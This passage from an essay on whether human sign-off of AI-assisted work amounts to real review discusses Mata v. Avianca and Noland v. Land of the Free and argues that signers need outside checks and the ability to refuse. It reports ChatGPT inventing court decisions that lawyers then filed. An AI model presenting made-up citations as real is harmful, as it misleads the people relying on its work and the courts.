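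The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in federal court in New York. Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT for legal research and drafted a filing that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. He wasn't admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing. LoDuca had checked its flow and grammar but hadn't read the cases. Judge Kevin Castel wrote that using a reliable AI tool was not inherently improper. He ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay a $5,000 penalty, partly because they continued to stand by the invented decisions after the court questioned them.

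LoDuca's signature made him responsible for reviewing the filing, but it was not evidence of a review, and he hadn't done one. The approvals without comment that He and colleagues counted at the software company aren't evidence of review either. The problem in New York came to light because Avianca's lawyers looked for the cited cases and couldn't find them.

Opposing lawyers don't always check the quotations in each other's briefs. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a 2025 appeal in California, nearly all the quotations from earlier cases in the opening brief were fabricated. The court fined the lawyer $10,000 but refused to award the other side its legal fees, partly because that side hadn't alerted the court to the false quotations.

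A signature is therefore more likely to reflect a real review when the signer expects someone else to check the work. Anyone with access to a legal database can look up the cases cited in a court filing. But nobody outside the retailer can check a refund in the same way, so its manager would have to re-examine a random sample of signed decisions, including approvals, which customers have no reason to complain about.

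The signer also needs to be able to refuse to sign. A lawyer can ask the court for more time, and a kernel contributor can submit less code, but an employee who has to clear 1,000 refunds in a day can't take longer or do fewer.
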